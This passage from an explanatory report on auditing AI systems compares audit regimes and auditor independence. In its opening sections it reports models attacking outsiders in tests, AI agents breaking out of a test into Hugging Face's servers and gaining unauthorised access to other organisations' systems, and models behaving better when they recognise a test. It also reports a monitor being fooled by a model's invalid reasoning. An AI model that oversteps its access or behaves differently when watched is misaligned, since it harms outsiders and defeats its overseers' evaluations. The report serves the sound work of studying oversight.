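| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have become safer, or they may just be better at spotting tests. Suppose a new model recognised 95 per cent of tests and never attacked in those, but otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. It would attack in only 3 per cent of test runs, which would look like a twentyfold improvement, even though it would be as dangerous as Mythos 5 outside tests.

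On the same assumptions, a model would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of tests to reach Mythos 5.1's figure of 0.3 per cent, so some real improvement seems likely. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

A score of zero can mislead for other reasons too. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Bad results can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5, after all, had attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

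Auditors can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less useful. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities (*User awareness in frontier models*). When the user was identified as a well-known person in AI, Claude was slightly less confident and graded answers slightly more harshly. The average differences were small, at about 1.5 percentage points for confidence, but they were much larger for a few individuals. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3 per cent of their reasoning, even when it affected their behaviour. An auditor who logs in under her own name may therefore see different behaviour from what an ordinary customer sees, with no sign of this in the reasoning.

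Researchers also intervene inside the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that this awareness takes different forms. A model that interprets a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions is more likely to comply than one that interprets it as a test of its limits. Suppressing both forms together could therefore change the test result in ways that are hard to predict.

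The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also quotes the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the study of user identities, who cautions that sampling real conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

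### Monitoring systems in use

Continuous monitoring applies Chiodo's idea to a system's everyday use. Software records what the system does and flags anything unusual for a reviewer, so monitoring can catch behaviour that appears only outside tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before releasing it more widely to its own staff. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

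Monitoring takes a lot of resources because there are so many records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

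Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take a person about 85 years of full-time work, so companies use AI reviewers. But an AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the model it is checking, and bad reasoning can mislead it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

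Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If an auditor tests a fair hiring tool every week, using a test that wrongly reports bias 5 per cent of the time, she has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real bias. Monitoring also requires the employer to keep more data about applicants.

### From "no problem found" to "no problem"

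Anthropic's first scan shows the difference between finding no further problems and having none. How close an audit can come to establishing that there is no problem depends on the claim:

| Claim | How close an audit can come |
|---|---|
| The approved model gives this application a score of 62 | Very close, with a cryptographic proof |
| Last year the tool met the four-fifths rule | Very close if the logs are complete, since the auditor can count every decision |
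| The tool misreads fewer than one application in 1,000 | Fairly close, for applications like those tested |
| The tool has no hidden rule that rejects certain people | Not close, since the auditor can't try every input |
| The model will never attack outsiders | Not close, since it may behave differently when it isn't being tested |

The first two claims concern specific events or a finite set of records. Checking the third requires a large random sample. If the tool reads all of 3,000 randomly chosen applications correctly, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misreads no more than about one in 1,000. This result gives little evidence about a fault that someone has deliberately hidden, or about next year's applicants if they differ from those sampled.

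For the last two claims, an auditor can describe what she looked for and how hard she looked, but she cannot rule out a problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. The tests used 297 scenarios in which models worked as researchers inside AI companies. UK AISI advised readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios covered only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

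## Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

UK AISI is a government body that doesn't depend on fees from AI companies, so it was free to warn readers about the limits of its own results. An auditor working for a hiring vendor may find such a warning harder to write, because the vendor might not commission another report after one full of caveats.

The vendor can influence an audit. It usually chooses the auditor, so it can pick one known for leniency. It pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. It decides which records and staff the auditor sees, and the contract may let it delay or withhold the report. The largest AI companies have the same kind of influence. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give assessors confidential information under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing,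 scope and publication of the work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new registry of AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)).

To find out how often auditors give in to these incentives, someone has to compare what they report with what they should have reported. The best comparison so far comes from factories in India.

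### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

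Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly assigned the other 233 to a system with four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, by lottery.
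2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

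Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules and found that those plants' auditors had been inventing data. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that only 41 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a perfect result.

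Across all pollutants, the new system removed most of the false reporting:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |
| Largest possible share of "within the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The last row follows from the first two if auditors correctly passed every reading that really was within the limit. A favourable report should then have raised the regulator's confidence from 56 per cent to at most 66 per cent under the old system, whereas under the new one it could have raised that confidence from 62 per cent to as much as 92 per cent.

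The problem was mostly the auditors' relationship with the plants, not the auditors themselves. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. If so, changing auditors' relationship with clients makes more sense than searching for unusually honest auditors, and the Gujarat results fit that view.

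Six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure notice or cut the plant's electricity or water over 70 per cent of the time, but it rarely did either to plants slightly above the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a forum was ready to impose consequences.

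The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the one on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine, including the plants' past violations.

They also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. But the changes probably depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe one if nobody repeats the readings. And if plants still choose their auditors, re-checks have to outweigh the rewards of being known as lenient.

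### How far the results apply to AI

The Gujarat system depended on a second person being able to repeat the auditor's measurement, which some AI audits also allow. A statistician with the hiring tool's logs could recalculate the ratio between women's and men's selection rates and find out whether the auditor had invented the reported figure. Researchers could also look for the pattern that exposed the Indian auditors, by checking whether implausibly many published ratios fall just above 0.8.

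No comparable instrument exists for checking the claim that a model is unlikely to attack outsiders. Two honest evaluators may disagree about it, and if a regulator paid them for agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's answer. One way around this is to create cases in which someone already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly hide faults in a hiring tool and pay auditors according to how many they find. This would reward effort and honesty, at least for faults like the planted ones.

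Choosing auditors by lottery is also harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, but few organisations can examine the developer of a frontier model. Each also needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Even a lottery among three qualified evaluators would stop a company from picking the friendliest one.

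The nearest AI equivalent for payment is Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund so that no evaluator's income depends on pleasing one company. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. If the companies also decided who received the money, evaluators would have a reason to avoid upsetting the industry as a whole.

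The biggest difference between auditing a factory and auditing an AI company is access. A factory auditor can measure emissions with a probe in the chimney, but an outside auditor can't inspect an AI company's internal model or incident records unless the company cooperates. Having someone other than the company pay the auditor therefore helps little if the company still chooses what the auditor sees.

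### Why reputation was not enough

Concern for their reputation does not always stop auditors from approving misleading accounts, even though a firm that has approved frauds may lose its clients. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had as much reputation to lose as any auditor. Yet it approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts and overstated its profits, until shortly before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron. Andersen staff destroyed documents about Enron, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients long before then.

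Andersen did suffer from the damage to its reputation, but only after investors had lost their money. Reputation had also given it conflicting incentives, because investors want an auditor known to be strict, while a company with something to hide wants one known to be flexible, and the company does the hiring. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy let auditors charge more, but most auditors there still sold false readings.

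After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It gets its money from compulsory fees, so a company that dislikes its findings can't take its business elsewhere. The Act also limited the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

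These reforms resemble the re-checks in Gujarat but not the lottery or the central pool. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress declined to require it. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a board committee independent of the managers now has to do it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues said that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

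Who pays for credit ratings seems to affect them too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Proposed rules for AI auditors

Researchers raised the same problem in AI before frontier audits existed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed and interviewed people who audit algorithms. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings so that others could review them, and some formal evaluation of auditors, possibly leading to accreditation. They also wanted audits to involve the people most likely to be harmed, which would give auditors someone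 to answer to besides the client.

The more detailed January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for easy ones. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. On payment, the proposal asks only for urgent study of alternatives to fees from the audited company. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing, including the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

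Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that these evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that the companies they evaluate should not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on what they find. Those paid a flat fee may still hope to be hired again, however, because a company can hint at more work without explicitly offering it.

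Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds larger gaps in the Forum's longer standard for evaluators. Evaluators using its checklist report whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company they are evaluating or for a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman says that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed this conflict although the checklist didn't require it to.

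He also notes that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, is now assessing OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence poses a different danger from the audited company's, because it could make an evaluator too harsh.

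Audit firms want rules as well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that a September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence. She warns that a firm may end up assessing controls it helped to design. The warning is sound, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements would favour firms that already have accreditation.

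OpenAI's pilot scheme for outside assessors shows how such rules might work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Apollo Research, which also markets a monitoring product, is sending six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo insists on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. An evaluator with that right can report that it was refused access, even if it can't report what it would have found. But OpenAI still sets those limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

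### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

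Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

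The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited, and Korbak's account is about how he communicated, not whether he did. But the effect on future audits doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Employees who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what information it is missing.

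Written rules agreed before an audit starts would help both sides. They could list what staff may share, name someone to decide unclear cases quickly, and protect employees who follow the procedure. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees.

### Who audits the auditors?

If auditors need someone to check them, then whoever checks them needs checking too, and so on without end. This objection implies that an audit never gives anyone a reason for trust, because it only moves the need for trust to someone further away.

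In Gujarat, engineering colleges re-checked auditors' readings. Nobody routinely re-checked the colleges, yet auditors' overstatement fell by about four-fifths. The colleges had less reason to lie than the auditors did, because they never audited these plants themselves and the plants couldn't hire or dismiss them. The colleges didn't have to repeat every reading. If they picked readings independently, an auditor who invented ten would have had an 89 per cent chance of having at least one re-checked. A second layer of checking can therefore be much smaller than the first, provided its members have less reason to lie. However, Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

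Institutions can also check one another instead of relying on a higher authority to check them all. New York City enforces its law on hiring tools, the state comptroller examined how well the city enforced it, and journalists and voters can judge the comptroller. None of them has to be fully trusted as long as each has some reason to expose the others' failures.

When the evidence is public, people can check some findings themselves instead of relying on another auditor to check the first. ProPublica published the data behind its COMPAS investigation, so the software's developer and independent academics could repeat the calculations without trusting ProPublica. The dispute that followed was over fairness rather than the calculations.

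Evidence about frontier AI is often confidential, so more depends on evaluators checking one another. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This helps only if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members share funders and personnel. Much of their money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, and a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations are in OpenAI's pilot. These ties don't show that either would soften a finding, but agreement between the two is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

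Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for independent analysis of auditors' work and publish the results. This could let outsiders spot lenient auditors without seeing anything confidential.

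## Which audits are required, and what have audits achieved?

Rules on auditors' independence matter only if someone commissions an audit, and in December 2026 few laws require one. Three laws require some kind of check on AI, and a voluntary accord with the White House promises one:

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for recruitment software (from December 2027) | The vendor itself | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Regulators, if they ask; the public sees a database entry | Orders to fix or withdraw the tool, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
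| Illinois law on frontier AI (audits from 2028) | A third party that the developer hires | The law's disclosure rules and the developer's own safety framework | State officials and the public, with redactions | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| New York City law on hiring tools (since July 2023) | An independent auditor that the employer or vendor hires | No pass mark; the auditor compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity | The public | Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation for not auditing or publishing, but none for a bad result |
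| White House accord (auditor hired by 31 December 2026) | An external auditor that each company hires | No common standard in the published timetable | No duty to publish in the timetable | No penalty |

### Self-assessment in the European Union

Under the AI Act, a vendor of recruitment software must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. The vendor does this itself, through a procedure called internal control, and no outside examination is required. It checks its quality management and uses its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

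Most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including exam marking, credit scoring and asylum decisions, follow the same procedure. Systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features need an outside assessor unless the provider fully applies official technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves an outside assessor.

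The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for recruitment software to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. There are therefore no results yet, and nobody knows how many unsound tools vendors will pass when they assess their own products.

A vendor that assesses itself has at least as much reason to be lenient as an auditor it pays. The main safeguard is that national regulators can later demand the vendor's documents, order it to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine it. Whether this deters vendors will depend on how many tools regulators examine. The documents should at least exist, so the Act may make tools easier to audit more than it increases the auditing itself.

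The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them for systemic risks, and developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate these models, appoint experts to evaluate them, and fine developers. Experts the AI Office appoints don't depend on the developer for future work, which is an advantage over the other schemes in the table.

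### Illinois requires audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

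The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An Illinois audit therefore won't examine whether a model ranks women below equally qualified men.

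Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and not mislead people about these risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

This is a compliance audit, but the developer writes much of the standard. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protection of unreleased models against theft, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer that promised never to release a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would break the law by releasing one, while a developer that promised only to weigh that risk carefully could release the same model and pass its audit. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise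 less.

Lawmakers had an understandable reason for this approach. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes little agreement on the key risks, and says evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise without settling how safe AI should be. The frameworks are also public, so critics can at least criticize weak ones.

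To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old audit system.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but they would make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's reasoning.

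Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must explain why. It may still make those redactions if the officials ask for access to the report, so the people with the power to act on a finding may not see all the evidence for it.

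The Act also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues. Auditors are not on that list. An employee who reported a problem to an auditor first might therefore have no protection under the Act, which looks like a serious gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Only the attorney general can sue. A bad audit result is not itself a violation, but it could reveal one, such as a false statement or a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company the audit rule covers. The damage the report does to a company's reputation may be greater than the financial harm from the penalty.

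### California and Virginia prepare for audits

California regulates both frontier AI developers and auditors but doesn't require the developers to hire the auditors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it also provides for reports of critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets penalties that the state's attorney general enforces.

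*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to check what they say. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Without capable evaluators, the state would have to accept much of the companies' evidence without checking it.

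Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 should help supply them. One, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general.

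The law also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing. An earlier version would also have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. The final version forbids audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It is debatable whether that excludes someone who left the company last month.

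SB 813 addresses auditors' expertise by requiring a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The state can suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, poor records or misrepresentation. They must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to report how many companies failed their assessments.

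SB 813 also states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so testing a model for dangerous abilities without judging its developer's legal compliance might not count.

The legal benefit of passing an audit also shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. Under an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing lawsuits over injury or damage would have presumed that a company with a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's criteria is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The change is probably wise while nobody knows how many unsound systems would pass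 an audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws as well as the Illinois one, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission and state safety standards from SB 813, but still thought it premature for California to have its own framework for verification organisations. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, up to a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors of frontier developers may start work before any state has registered them.

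Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797, which the governor approved in April 2026, requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The study must also cover existing standards, other states' practices and the cost to the state. Legislators set aside $25,000 for the study. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), but HB 797 doesn't commit the state to one.

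### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed on dates for these steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

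There is no fixed date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with auditors on December 31 and then wait years for a report. The auditors may also start before they have much to audit against, because the companies' minimum standards aren't due until a month later. The timetable includes no commitment to publish the auditors' findings.

A company that misses the deadlines faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until the accord has legal force, only the company that hired the auditor is certain to see the findings.

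The accord could still be useful. It covers six of the most important AI companies, and it starts a year before Illinois's audits. Auditors would gain experience, and companies would have to work out how to give outsiders access. But the public will learn little from it unless the companies publish the results, and the administration's record on openness is not encouraging. MLex reports that the administration has been criticized for keeping private the details of a separate voluntary assessment scheme, which Trump promised in a June executive order.

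### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, provides the best evidence of what a legal duty to audit achieves, because the city has required audits for longer than the other places. The yearly audit uses the same ratio of selection rates as the four-fifths rule, calculated for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

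Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer complies whether it publishes a ratio of 0.73 or 0.4, though either might lead to a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city intended publicity to put pressure on employers, which can work only if employers publish their ratios and somebody reads them.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

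The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, counting a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that told its recruiter to read only the fifty highest-scoring applications would probably be covered. If it told her to treat the score as one of several equal factors, the employer could decide that the law didn't apply, even if she still read only the top fifty.

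The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which is unknown. It was about 5 per cent if all of them did, about 46 per cent if one in ten did, and 100 per cent if only the 18 that published audits did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

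The published audits may also be unrepresentative. If an employer publishes an audit that shows a large gap between men and women, it gives potential litigants evidence. Its lawyers may advise it to stop using the tool, or conclude that the law doesn't apply. If so, the published audits will make employers' tools look better than they are. The rules also let several employers rely on one audit that pools their data, which can hide problems at individual employers.

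Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also criticised the law for relying on transparency, which doesn't stop an employer from using a biased tool.

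The state comptroller's December 2025 report explains why the city did so little about employers that ignored the law. The department responsible relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

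Relying on complaints works badly for hiring tools, because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that software scored her. The employers that comply least are therefore the least likely to attract complaints. The city has promised improvements, and proactive checks might produce better results. But the law's wording would still let employers decide whether they are covered, and to prove an employer wrong, inspectors would need to see how its recruiters use the scores.

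### Companies named in a public audit

An uninvited audit with no legal force had clearer effects. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results before publication, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw.

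*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first audit was published. It used the same photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and added two companies.

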